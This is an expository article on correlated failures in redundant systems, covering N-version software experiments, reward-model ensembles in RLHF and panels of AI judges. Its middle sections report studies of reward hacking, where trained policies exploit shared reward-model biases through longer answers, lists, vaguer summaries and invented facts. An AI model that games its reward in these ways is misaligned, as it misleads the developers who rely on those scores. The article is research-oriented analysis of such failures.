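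Programs often failed on the same inputs even when they came from different agents or were written in different languages. Ron and colleagues compared programs from different agent systems and found 158 pairs in which both programs had failed at least once. In 87 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Random testing triggered the shared mistake on only about one input in 2,400, but anyone who knew about it could trigger it at will by choosing three points that form a flat triangle and a radius between those of the two circles.

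Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all, and took the majority vote within each group. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed. Had the programs failed independently, the average group would have failed on fewer than one of the million inputs.

Much of that improvement comes from outvoting the one poor program. Without that program, the average single program fails on about 173 inputs, not far above the groups' average of 131. The remaining failures are close to what we would see if 18 of the 48 programs shared a single fault that made them fail on the same 419 inputs. About 31% of groups would then contain at least two of the 18 and fail on all 419, which gives an average of 131 failures per group. The worst group did fail on 419 inputs. If this reading is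 right, more than a third of the AI-written programs had the same fault, while the most common fault in 1986 was in about a seventh of the students' programs.

Results from one task may not generalize, but a broader study found a similar pattern. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that twelve models wrote in five languages for 224 programming-contest problems. It compared the reliability gained by voting among programs with the gain expected if the programs failed independently. Voting achieved 0.43 of the expected gain for groups of three programs and 0.44 for groups of five. When all the programs came from the same model, it achieved less than 0.3.

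With five programs, the proportion of problems solved without any error rose from 0.88 to 0.91. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of language or prompt. Nogueira and colleagues also read the faulty code and found that programs that failed on different tests often had the same underlying fault. Counting joint failures can therefore make programs look more independent than they are.

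### Whether several versions are worth their cost

Voting reduced failures in both Launch Interceptor experiments, by a factor of about 19 for the students' programs and about three for the AI agents' programs. In 1997 the software engineer Les Hatton argued that a vote among three ordinary programs would be more reliable than one excellent program that took the same total effort, even though the three do not fail independently.

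In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) accept that several versions are more reliable on average than one, but object to Hatton's assumption that the gain from voting grows as the individual programs improve. They tested this assumption by removing the worst of Knight and Leveson's programs one at a time. The gain fell from 19 to 7 after four removals, then rose to 59 after ten, which broadly supports Hatton.

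The NASA programs showed the opposite trend. Voting reduced failures 64-fold when single programs failed on 0.6% of inputs, but only halved them when single programs failed on 0.004%. Littlewood and colleagues admit that neither experiment was designed for this question. They conclude that the trend can go either way, and that a developer can hardly tell which in advance.

Ron and colleagues say their results confirm Hatton's claim that N-version programming is useful despite correlated faults. The results do confirm this, but only for three programs compared with an average single program. Hatton compared three programs with one that had received three times the effort, and Ron and colleagues did not test that comparison. AI agents have made extra versions cheap, which removes the old objection to their cost, but agents can also spend the same effort testing and correcting one program. More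 than half of the 48 programs had no observed failures, so a developer who could identify one of those would gain nothing from a vote.

Testing can show that programs do not fail independently, as Knight and Leveson's experiment did, but it can't show that they are independent enough for a system that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the developer might conclude that the programs were independent. Calculating the system's failure rate on that assumption would give a figure several hundred times too low.

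Before anyone relies on a vote, developers can also run the versions side by side and investigate every disagreement, including those in which the majority is wrong. Bishop reports that this procedure found 31 of 33 distinct faults in the reactor-protection programs. Comparing outputs cannot reveal a fault that produces the same wrong output in every version.

Many of the faults that separately written programs have in common come from their shared specification. In one early reactor experiment, the specification caused 12 of the 104 faults, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Testing had removed most of the programmers' separate mistakes but few of the shared ones. The specification faults were mostly gaps and ambiguities, which programmers may interpret differently. But if a specification is clear and wrong, every program that correctly follows it will do the wrong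 thing, and voting will not help. Bishop therefore suggests that it may make more sense to put the diversity at a higher level, in systems that protect against the same danger by different means.

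## Reward models trained on the same preferences

Reward models that learn from the same human choices are much like programmers who work from the same specification. A reward model is usually a language model that developers have adapted to score answers. They train it on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. If they train five such models on one set of comparisons and combine the scores with an aggregation rule, the models form an ensemble.

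### From comparisons to scores

Most developers fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning scores into choices. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the model assumes that

P(y₂ preferred to y₁) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

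The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt changes none of the predictions, and the comparisons don't determine where zero lies. This is harmless with a single reward model, but it can make the median or minimum of several models' scores meaningless. Suppose one model gives answer A 2 points and answer B 1 point, while another gives A 0 and B 3. The minimum is 0 for A and 1 for B, so B wins. If the second model's scores were both 10 points higher, the minimum would be 2 for A and 1 for B, so A would win and the second model wouldn't affect the result. The mean prefers B in both cases, because the extra points raise both answers equally.

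*Helping or Herding?*, by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues at Google, solves this by adding a small penalty during training on the square of r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻), the sum of the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. Each pair's scores then centre roughly on zero in every model. Afrin and Shihab (2026) point out in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that putting all the models on one overall scale is not enough, because the offsets can still differ from prompt to prompt and make the models seem to disagree more than they do.

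### Training a policy against the score

Developers then train the policy to earn high scores without moving too far from its starting point π₀. They maximise

E[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy π has drifted. It is the average, over the answers the policy now gives, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. It is measured in nats and is zero if the policy has not changed. λ sets how heavily drift is penalised.

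*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact solution to this problem to study reward hacking. The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward and λ is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to one. If the reward model overrates an answer by one point and λ is 1, the mistake multiplies that answer's odds against a correctly scored one by about 2.7. If λ is 0.2, it multiplies them by about 148. A stronger penalty reduces the damage from such errors but also limits real improvement.

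Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-K selection, the policy generates K answers and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The drift is at most ln K − (K − 1)/K, or about 3.2 nats for 64 answers and 8.4 for 12,500.

With either method, true quality often rises at first and then falls while the reward model's score keeps going up. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

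### An ensemble that nearly removed the problem

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of ensembles as a remedy for over-optimisation in language models. It used a method from Leo Gao and colleagues in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human judges. The gold model, which had 7 billion parameters, compared pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and the researchers trained much smaller reward models on its choices. They treated the gold model's score as the true value of an answer, so they could see exactly when over-optimisation began. In some experiments they flipped a quarter of the labels, because human annotators disagree about that often.

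The ensembles usually had five reward models, which started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same comparisons. They differed only in the random seed, which set the initial values of the scoring layer and the order of the training data. Coste and colleagues tried three rules for combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

In best-of-K selection from as many as 12,500 drafts, neither taking the ensemble's minimum score nor penalising variance led to over-optimisation, but taking the mean did when the labels were noisy. The ensembles' final gold scores were higher than the average for a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

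Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a drift penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but did not remove it. Adding a small penalty of λ = 0.01 removed the rest without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be twenty times as large, which lowered the final gold score.

The members' disagreement suggests why caution helped. With noisy labels, the variance of the five scores grew about 2.5-fold when a policy was trained on their mean, but only about 20% when it was trained with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean was apparently finding answers that only some members overrated. A penalty on disagreement can discourage such errors because the members do not all share them.

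### Five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds

Two months later, Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on human preference data. They also examined whether it matters when in training the members start to differ.

The researchers pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times, changing only the random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of text each copy was trained on. They then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model, again with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each task at each of three model sizes. A fine-tuning ensemble contained five reward models from one pretrained copy, and a pretraining ensemble contained one from each of the five copies.

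The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries faithful to the article. For the news task, the reward models learned from labelled examples of whether one text follows from another, not from preferences.

The 25 models for each task had similar accuracy on comparisons like those in the training data. The largest summary models, with 3 billion parameters, were right 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed much more when they were used to choose the best of many drafts. When one of these summary models chose the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for summaries picked at random. Models from the same pretrained copy gave those choices 2.63, and models from other copies gave them 2.35. About a quarter of the apparent gain therefore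 disappeared when a model with different pretraining did the scoring, but only about a ninth disappeared when the pretraining was the same, so varying only the fine-tuning seed leaves much of a reward model's error in place.

The ensembles' results reflect this difference. The table shows how often the best of 64 Reddit summaries beat the policy's ordinary summary, based on scores from a larger T5 reward model. Each ensemble averaged its members' scores.

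| Size of each reward model | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

At the largest size, the pretraining ensemble cut the share of lost comparisons from 14.7% to 10%. But an ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models, with 3.85 billion parameters in total, only matched one 3-billion-parameter model. A developer with a fixed budget might do as well by training one bigger reward model.

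The aggregation rule mattered less than the seeds. For the largest pretraining ensemble, the win rate was 90.0% with the mean, 89.5% with the mean minus the standard deviation, 88.9% with the median and 88.3% with the minimum. The cautious rules did slightly better only with the smallest reward models.

Reinforcement learning took the policies much further from their starting points than best-of-K selection did. In some runs, the evaluator's score fell even as the training objective improved. This was most common with single reward models, but it also happened with many fine-tuning ensembles. With pretraining ensembles, it happened only when the members were the smallest size.

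The T5 evaluator had learned from the same preference data as the reward models it was checking, so it could share their mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues repeated some of the comparisons with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those data. The ensembles still beat single reward models, but PaLM 2's evaluations also revealed more hacking, with win rates falling as the policies drifted. The experiment suggests that a held-out signal, which developers keep out of training and use only to check the result, can miss reward hacking if it learned from the same comparisons as the training signal.

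### Behaviour that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues then examined the trained policies' outputs and found five changes that pretraining ensembles had not prevented.

About 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data were lists. After training, lists made up about half of the answers from the policy trained with the ensemble, and about half for three of the five members when each was used alone to train a policy. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did a measure of how much they copied from the post. News summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. A short, vague summary makes few claims that could be false, so it scores well for accuracy while telling the reader less.

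Eisenstein and colleagues think the members of an ensemble extrapolate in the same way. Earlier research had found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well on close calls but underestimate it on examples far from their training data. Training pushes the policy's outputs toward such examples, where all the members can be wrong together.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that people slightly preferred longer summaries but saw only summaries of similar length. Five reward models trained on their preferences might learn to add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for each extra sentence. A summary with ten extra sentences would then score between 8 and 12, even if readers would find it tedious. Even the most cautious rule, taking the lowest score, ranks it above a summary with one extra sentence, by 8 to 0.8. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean gives the same ranking, with scores of about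 8.6 and 0.86. The models disagree more as the summary grows, but their mean score grows just as fast. A variance penalty would eventually discourage extra sentences, because variance grows with the square of their number. With the weight of 0.5 that worked best for Coste and colleagues, this would start after the fiftieth extra sentence.

This explanation fits the Reddit summaries well, since the preferred ones in the data were slightly longer. It fits the lists less well, because preferred and rejected answers contained lists about equally often. The reward models may have learned to give high scores to something that usually comes with a list.

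### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious ensembles "practically" eliminate over-optimisation, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Their results are more alike than these conclusions suggest. In both studies, ensembles nearly always beat single reward models, and Coste and colleagues still saw some over-optimisation under reinforcement learning until they added a drift penalty.

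The experiments differ mainly in what they could detect. Coste and colleagues used the gold model both to supply the labels and to give the final score. If it overvalued lists, a policy that wrote more lists would have counted as better. Their experiment could show whether small reward models had learned to reproduce the gold model's scores, but not whether those scores were right. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and read the outputs, so they could notice an answer that every reward model scored highly for a bad reason.

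The synthetic labels also suited an ensemble, because Coste and colleagues added noise to them at random. This may help explain why the cautious rules did better in their study. Their main experiments used reward models with only 44 million parameters, and small models trained on noisy labels probably each make many mistakes that the others don't share. Eisenstein and colleagues likewise suggest that high variance may be a bigger problem for small reward models.

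The two studies also trained their policies differently. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each value of λ. Coste and colleagues tracked drift and reward during a run, so at any given amount of drift a policy might not yet have found the highest-scoring behaviour available.

For a developer who trains on human preferences, the less optimistic conclusion is the better guide.

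### What more members can add

Monteiro Paes and colleagues have since proved how quickly an ensemble improves as it grows. Suppose a developer independently draws n reward models from the many that a training procedure can produce, then trains the best possible policy on their mean score. As n grows, the true reward of that policy approaches the true reward of a policy trained on the average score of all the models the procedure can produce. The expected gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. Halving this bound requires four times as many models, for example twenty instead of five.

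If the reward models are unbiased, r̄ equals the true reward, and a large enough ensemble gets arbitrarily close to the best policy. If they share a bias, r̄ contains it too, and the ensemble converges to the policy produced by training on that biased score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues offer this as the explanation for the shared hacks that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

The theorem also helps explain why varying the pretraining seed improved results more than varying the fine-tuning seed. If every member starts from one pretrained copy, r̄ includes that copy's peculiarities, and adding members will not remove them. Drawing members from many pretrained copies averages those peculiarities out, which changes the score the ensemble converges to. Mistakes in the preference data remain in both cases.

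The proof guarantees little about an ensemble of five. Its upper bound on the loss of true reward is the error in the scores times a constant, which in the worst case is e^(2B/λ)/λ, where B is the largest possible score. With B = 1 and λ = 0.1, this constant is nearly five billion. The theorem also covers only the mean, and only policies that solve the training problem exactly. In the paper's experiments, common reinforcement-learning methods fell well short of an exact solution.

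A different limit comes from the preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a simplified model in which the true values of answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The developer knows nothing about these values except the results of M comparisons. If D is the permitted drift and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the average gain in true reward is at most

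σ √(2 min{D, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

This limit holds for every way of using the comparisons, so in this model it applies to an ensemble of any size. Once D passes the logarithm, allowing more drift no longer raises the limit. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises that threshold by only about 2.3 nats. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted pattern with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and single reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, and it fitted the results closely. Their model leaves out what a reward model learns in pretraining, which is one possible source of information that an ensemble could use and the comparisons lack.

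### Cheaper ensembles

Much of the later work has tried to reduce the computation that ensembles need. In tests with the small language model TinyLlama, *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) found that an ensemble of four reward models took four times as long as one model, both to train and to score answers.

An ensemble needs less compute and memory if its members share most of their parameters. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, gave one 1.3-billion-parameter model three separate scoring layers. They report that this closed the gap that over-optimisation had opened with an ordinary reward model. Another method trains several reward models and averages their parameters into one model. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* describes this as a way to smooth out the models' separate errors.

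Fu and Xue combine the two ideas. They copy parts of one model into eight "experts", one of which is always active while the others specialise in different inputs. They train the experts on preferences, then merge all eight into a single reward model. It takes twice as long to train as an ordinary one but scores answers just as fast. With TinyLlama, the gold score of a policy trained on an ordinary reward model rose early and then collapsed. With the merged model, the gold score peaked higher and then declined, but stayed well above the score with the ordinary model.

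The best merged model also narrowly beat a four-member ensemble that used the mean. With GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, the merged model's policy won 22% of comparisons, the ensemble's won 18%, and the rest were ties. A version with fewer active experts lost to the same ensemble, 12% to 17%.

All three methods save money by making their members more alike. Fu and Xue's experts start as identical copies and learn from the same preferences, and the gold model that checks them also learns from those preferences. Merging may remove errors that differ between members, but there is no obvious way for it to remove an error in the preferences they all learn from.

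### Reward models from different families

Few developers would pretrain a large model five times just to build an ensemble, but they can combine reward models built on different companies' language models, which differ in much more than their random seeds.

These differences persist after training on the same preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. Both were given the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The model based on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one based on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest. The researchers found the same leanings in the original language models. When they compared Llama and Gemma models of many sizes, up to 70 billion parameters, the difference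 appeared in all 21 pairings and generally grew with size.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained reward models based on Qwen and Llama on data from the same pool of comparisons and matched their accuracy at 79.8%. They then trained policies against each reward model and asked the policies about laws, novels and towns that do not exist. Policies trained on the Qwen reward model invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. Those trained on the Llama reward model did so in 17% to 30%, but they also left most ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

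The two reward models therefore encouraged different tricks, but neither checked facts. When a user suggested a wrong answer, both gave about the same score to a response that adopted it as to one that did not. The gold score, an average from two larger reward models, was 0.4 to 1.4 standard deviations lower for responses that adopted the wrong answer.

Wang and colleagues also trained a Qwen policy on the minimum of two reward models from different families. Two Gemma 4 models judged how often its answers beat those of the starting policy.

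| Reward used in training | Gold score | Judges' win rate | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen reward model alone | 1.67 | 66.6% | 424 |
| Minimum of two families | 1.78 | 61.4% | 728 |
| Gold score itself | 2.24 | 75.7% | 525 |

The ensemble helped according to the gold score. The share of the reward gain that the gold score did not support also fell, from 41% to 22%. But the judges preferred the policy trained on a single reward model to the one trained on the ensemble, whose answers were much longer.

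Length is a plausible cause. In the separate training runs, the scores that the Qwen and Llama reward models gave a Qwen policy both rose with answer length about three times as steeply as the gold score. Taking the lower of the two scores cannot remove a length bonus that both include. The result is uncertain because it comes from two training runs that differed noticeably. Wang and colleagues asked their questions about invented laws and towns only of policies trained on one reward model, so it is unknown whether each model in the pair would have offset the tricks that fooled the other.

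More preference data had a clearer effect. When single reward models picked the best of 64 responses, the share of the gain that did not appear in the gold score fell from 42% with 5,000 comparisons to 17% with 80,000.

All of these experiments used reward models that are small by current standards. The largest ensemble members, in the 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, had 3 billion parameters, and those in the 2026 experiments had fewer than 2 billion. In the 2023 study, a pretraining ensemble outperformed a single model by 3.6 percentage points at the smallest size, 5.8 at the middle size and 4.7 at the largest. These results give little basis for predicting what would happen with a model a hundred times as large.

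## Panels of AI judges and the answers they select

Developers can also get scores without training a reward model, by prompting an ordinary language model, called a judge, to grade answers. The judges on a panel can come from companies with different training data and methods, so they might share fewer mistakes than reward models trained on the same comparisons. Developers mostly use panels to evaluate models, but they can also use the scores to choose which of many answers to keep, which gives the judges' errors more influence.

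### Nine judges, about two independent votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often judges make the same mistakes. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, each judge read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct.

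Kohli recorded which items each judge got wrong and calculated the correlation between these records for all 36 pairs of judges. The average correlation ρ was 0.391, on a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. A formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish converts this into an effective number of signals, the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the n correlated ones:

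effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For this panel, the formula gives an effective number of 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise it above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. Groups of five judges had an effective number of 1.96 on average, so going from five judges to nine added only 0.22.

The judges' errors were correlated. Of the 1,000 items, all nine judges were right on 290 and all nine were wrong on 51. If they had erred independently, all nine would be expected to be wrong on fewer than one item. About half of the 51 shared failures involved wrongly choosing "contradiction", which was the correct label for only 16.5% of the test items.

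The judges were unanimous on 319 items, and their verdict was correct on 90.9% of them. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was correct only 63.1% of the time, so unanimous verdicts were more reliable. But they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas unanimous verdicts from independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

Some of these errors are debatable. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had chosen the judges' wrong label. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the correlation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67.

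Kohli also tested whether the judges failed together simply because some items were hard, which is how Eckhardt and Lee explained joint failures in software. The test sorted items into three levels of difficulty by how much people disagreed about them, then simulated independent judges with the real judges' error rates at each level. A majority vote among the simulated judges was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real panel. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of this 22-point gap, or 13.5% with ten levels. But items can be hard for language models without being hard for people, and this test would miss that kind of difficulty.

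Choosing judges from different companies helped very little. The average correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different companies. The most strongly correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

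Weighting the votes did not help much either. One established method, Dawid–Skene, estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes alone. It scored 70.7%, slightly worse than a plain majority vote. The method can go wrong when errors are correlated, because a judge that shares the majority's mistakes looks reliable. Weighting judges by their accuracy on labelled items gave 72.2%. Across four datasets, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the actual panel and the simulated independent one. A third method, which set the weights using the correlations between judges' errors, closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority vote on another.

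### Comparing a panel with its average judge or its best judge

Kohli's panel roughly tied with its best member in the main test and lost to its best member in three others. In *SynthAVE*, however, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) at Amazon found that the majority vote of 21 judges beat every individual judge. They created the judges by giving each of seven models three different prompts, and asked them whether each of 12,726 product descriptions supported a stated fact, such as the product's colour.

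| Task | Judges | Effective number | Majority vote | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence imply another? | 9 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same task with other sentences | 9 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Which hypothesis explains the observations? | 9 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Which of two responses is better? | 9 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Does the description support the fact? | 21 | 2.6 | 95.2% | 92.1% |

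The effective number measures how much the judges' errors overlap. It was low in every test, including the one the panel won, so it is not enough to decide whether a panel is worth using. Whether a vote beats the best judge also depends on how much better that judge is than the rest.

How much a panel helps therefore depends on which single judge it is compared with. In Kohli's main test, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time. The panel beat that by 4.5 points, but beat the best judge by only 0.2. In the Amazon test, the panel beat the average judge by about seven points and the best by three. Much of the interest in panels comes from a 2024 paper by Pat Verga and colleagues, who reported that several small models could outperform one large judge. Kohli argues that the two results are compatible because Verga's team compared the panel with an average judge.

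When judges' numerical scores are averaged, the squared error of the mean score cannot exceed the judges' average squared error. A panel can still do worse than its best judge, because weaker judges can outvote the best one. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tried all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models answering test questions. On a hard test, the majority vote was on average ten points less accurate than the group's best member, and on an easier mix of tests it was two points less accurate. Mixing models helped when they were about equally accurate, beating three separate answers from the single best model by 2.7 points on average, although the gain was smaller and not statistically significant on a second test.

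For a developer with labelled examples of the task, the best single judge is the right comparison for a panel, because the developer can identify that judge and use it alone at a fraction of the cost. The best judge may differ between tasks. Of Kohli's nine judges, Qwen3-32B was the best on the first set of sentences and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second. A developer without labels can't tell which judge is best and may pick a poor one. Single judges in the Amazon test ranged from 76% to 92%, so a vote protected against a bad choice.

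The Amazon result also depends partly on how the researchers decided which labels were correct. A generating program had given every product an initial label. Experts reviewed only the 11% of labels that the panel's majority disputed, and the researchers accepted the other 89% because the panel agreed with them. When an expert later checked 400 of the accepted labels, 12 were wrong. The researchers therefore estimate that about 2.1% of the final labels are wrong, and the panel's answers on those items are wrongly counted as correct. If they were counted as errors, the panel's accuracy would be about 93%. The best single judge would then be more accurate than the panel only if it had been right on at least about half of the mislabelled items. Because the judges' errors were so correlated, the panel was probably still more accurate, but by less than three points.

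Scarinci and colleagues also found that using different models helped more than using different prompts. Three models with one prompt each reached 91.8% on average, while one model with three prompts reached 89.9%. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 when one model was given two prompts, compared with 0.34 for two different models. Kohli found a much smaller difference because that comparison paired distinct models from one company, not the same model with a new prompt.

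### When a judge breaks down

Panels have a clearer advantage when single judges sometimes fail completely. A judge may give every answer top marks, or it may return text that the scoring program can't read and records as zeros. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, counted unreadable outputs from 13 judges. The average rate was 0.6% on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, where the smallest judge failed on 33% of prompts.

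One extreme score can pull a mean far from the other scores. Acharya and colleagues recommend the geometric median instead. If each judge rates an answer on several qualities, such as correctness and coherence, its ratings can be plotted as a point. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' points. The median's error stays bounded however extreme the bad ratings are, as long as fewer than half of the judges fail.

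In one test, each judge's ratings were replaced with a random mixture of the lowest and highest marks 30% of the time. On ratings from 0 to 4, a panel of three small judges had a typical error of 1.18 when their ratings were combined with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean. A single judge with 18 times as many parameters as the whole panel had an error of 1.55 when its ratings were corrupted at the same rate. Without any corruption, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's, so the protection sacrificed little accuracy.

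The researchers corrupted each judge independently, so these errors were separate. Even so, at a 30% corruption rate, at least two of the three judges will be corrupted by chance on about 22% of items. The geometric median does not remove an error that the judges share, and neither do the mean, the ordinary median or the minimum.

Acharya and colleagues also measured whether their judges tended to come close to the reference ratings on the same items. The correlation between judges was 0.45 to 0.53, which makes three judges worth about one and a half independent ones. In their experiments, accuracy improved sharply up to three judges and hardly at all with a fourth.

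### The chance that every judge is wrong

The effective number depends only on correlations between pairs of judges, but Chen proves that with three or more models, these correlations do not determine how often all the models are wrong together. In a made-up example of why, two three-judge panels each give yes-or-no verdicts on 1,000 questions.

| Number of questions | First panel | Second panel |
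|---|---|---|
| Each judge is wrong | 100 | 100 |
| Any given pair is wrong together | 40 | 40 |
| All three are wrong | 40 | 0 |
| The majority is wrong | 40 | 120 |

In the first panel, all three judges get the same 40 questions wrong, and each judge also makes 60 mistakes alone. In the second, each pair of judges gets a different set of 40 questions wrong that the third judge gets right, and each judge makes 20 mistakes alone. In both panels, the correlation between any two judges is 0.33 and the effective number is 1.8. Yet a majority vote makes 40 errors in the first panel and 120 in the second, compared with 100 for a single judge in either.

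A method that chooses one of the members' answers, whether by voting or by picking a model for each question, cannot be right when every member is wrong. Chen measured how often this happened for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the average pairwise correlation predicted 2.1%, and one fitted to every pair's correlation predicted 2.3%. The first prediction is exact for two models, but it fell steadily further below the observed rate as Chen added models to the pool.

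Chen attributes the shortfall to the same kind of common cause that limited the disk drive. If every model fails on certain questions, the rate at which all models fail together cannot drop below the share of such questions, however many models are added. The standard statistical model has no such floor, so its predicted rate keeps falling towards zero.

The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the estimate rests on only 17 problems. A wrong answer key or a grading fault could also make it look as if every model had failed a problem, and Chen had to regrade all the outputs after an early grading program marked down wordy models. However, the pattern reappeared in programming, where 18 models all failed the same 5 of 63 hard problems.

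It largely disappeared on multiple-choice questions. For every question in a graduate-level science set, at least one of 52 models chose the right option. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions and asked for free answers, every model failed the same ten. A panel of five AI judges graded these answers, so the figure also depends on their errors. When there are only a few options, some model in a large pool will often be right by luck. A pass-or-fail verdict has only two options, which makes a lucky guess even easier, so a dissenting vote on a large panel is weak evidence that any judge has spotted the mistake.

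### Selecting the best of many answers

All of these tests used items chosen without regard to the judges' scores. Best-of-K selection keeps the highest-scoring of K answers, so it favours answers that the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab calculate how much a panel reduces this effect.

The score of judge i is again a sum, q + s + dᵢ, of the answer's quality, a shared error and a separate error. If all these errors are independent of one another and average zero over the possible answers, the variance of the mean error of n judges is

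v = Var(s) + Var(d)/n.

Let σ² be the variance of one judge's total error. Two judges have only s in common, so the correlation ρ between their errors is Var(s)/σ². Then Var(s) = ρσ² and Var(d) = (1 − ρ)σ², which gives

v = σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

This equals σ² divided by the effective number, so Kohli's formula appears again. Adding judges shrinks only the second term.

With best-of-K selection, the panel's mean score overstates the chosen answer's quality by, on average, at most

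√(2v ln K).

The bound assumes that extreme errors are no more common than under a bell curve with variance v. Formally, the mean error z of a candidate must satisfy E[e^(λz)] ≤ e^(λ²v/2) for every number λ. The chosen answer's error cannot be larger than M, the largest error among the K candidates. For positive λ, e^(λM) is one of the K values of e^(λz), so it is no larger than their sum. Therefore

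e^(λE[M]) ≤ E[e^(λM)] ≤ K e^(λ²v/2).

Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives E[M] ≤ (ln K)/λ + λv/2. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 ln K / v), where it equals √(2v ln K).

The table applies the bound to 32 candidates, with an error variance of 1 for each judge. The last two columns also assume that quality and errors follow bell curves and that quality has a variance of 1. The quality of the best of the 32 candidates is then, on average, 2.07 above the mean.

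| Panel | v | Bound on overstatement | Average overstatement | Average quality of chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 2.63 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Four independent judges | 0.25 | 1.32 | 0.46 | 1.85 |
| Four judges, ρ = 0.5 | 0.625 | 2.08 | 1.01 | 1.62 |
| Endlessly many judges, ρ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.86 | 0.85 | 1.69 |

Four independent judges do better than any number of judges with a correlation of 0.5. Searching over more candidates can also cancel a panel's gains. With 1,024 candidates, the bound for infinitely many judges with ρ = 0.5 is 2.63, the same as for one judge with 32 candidates.

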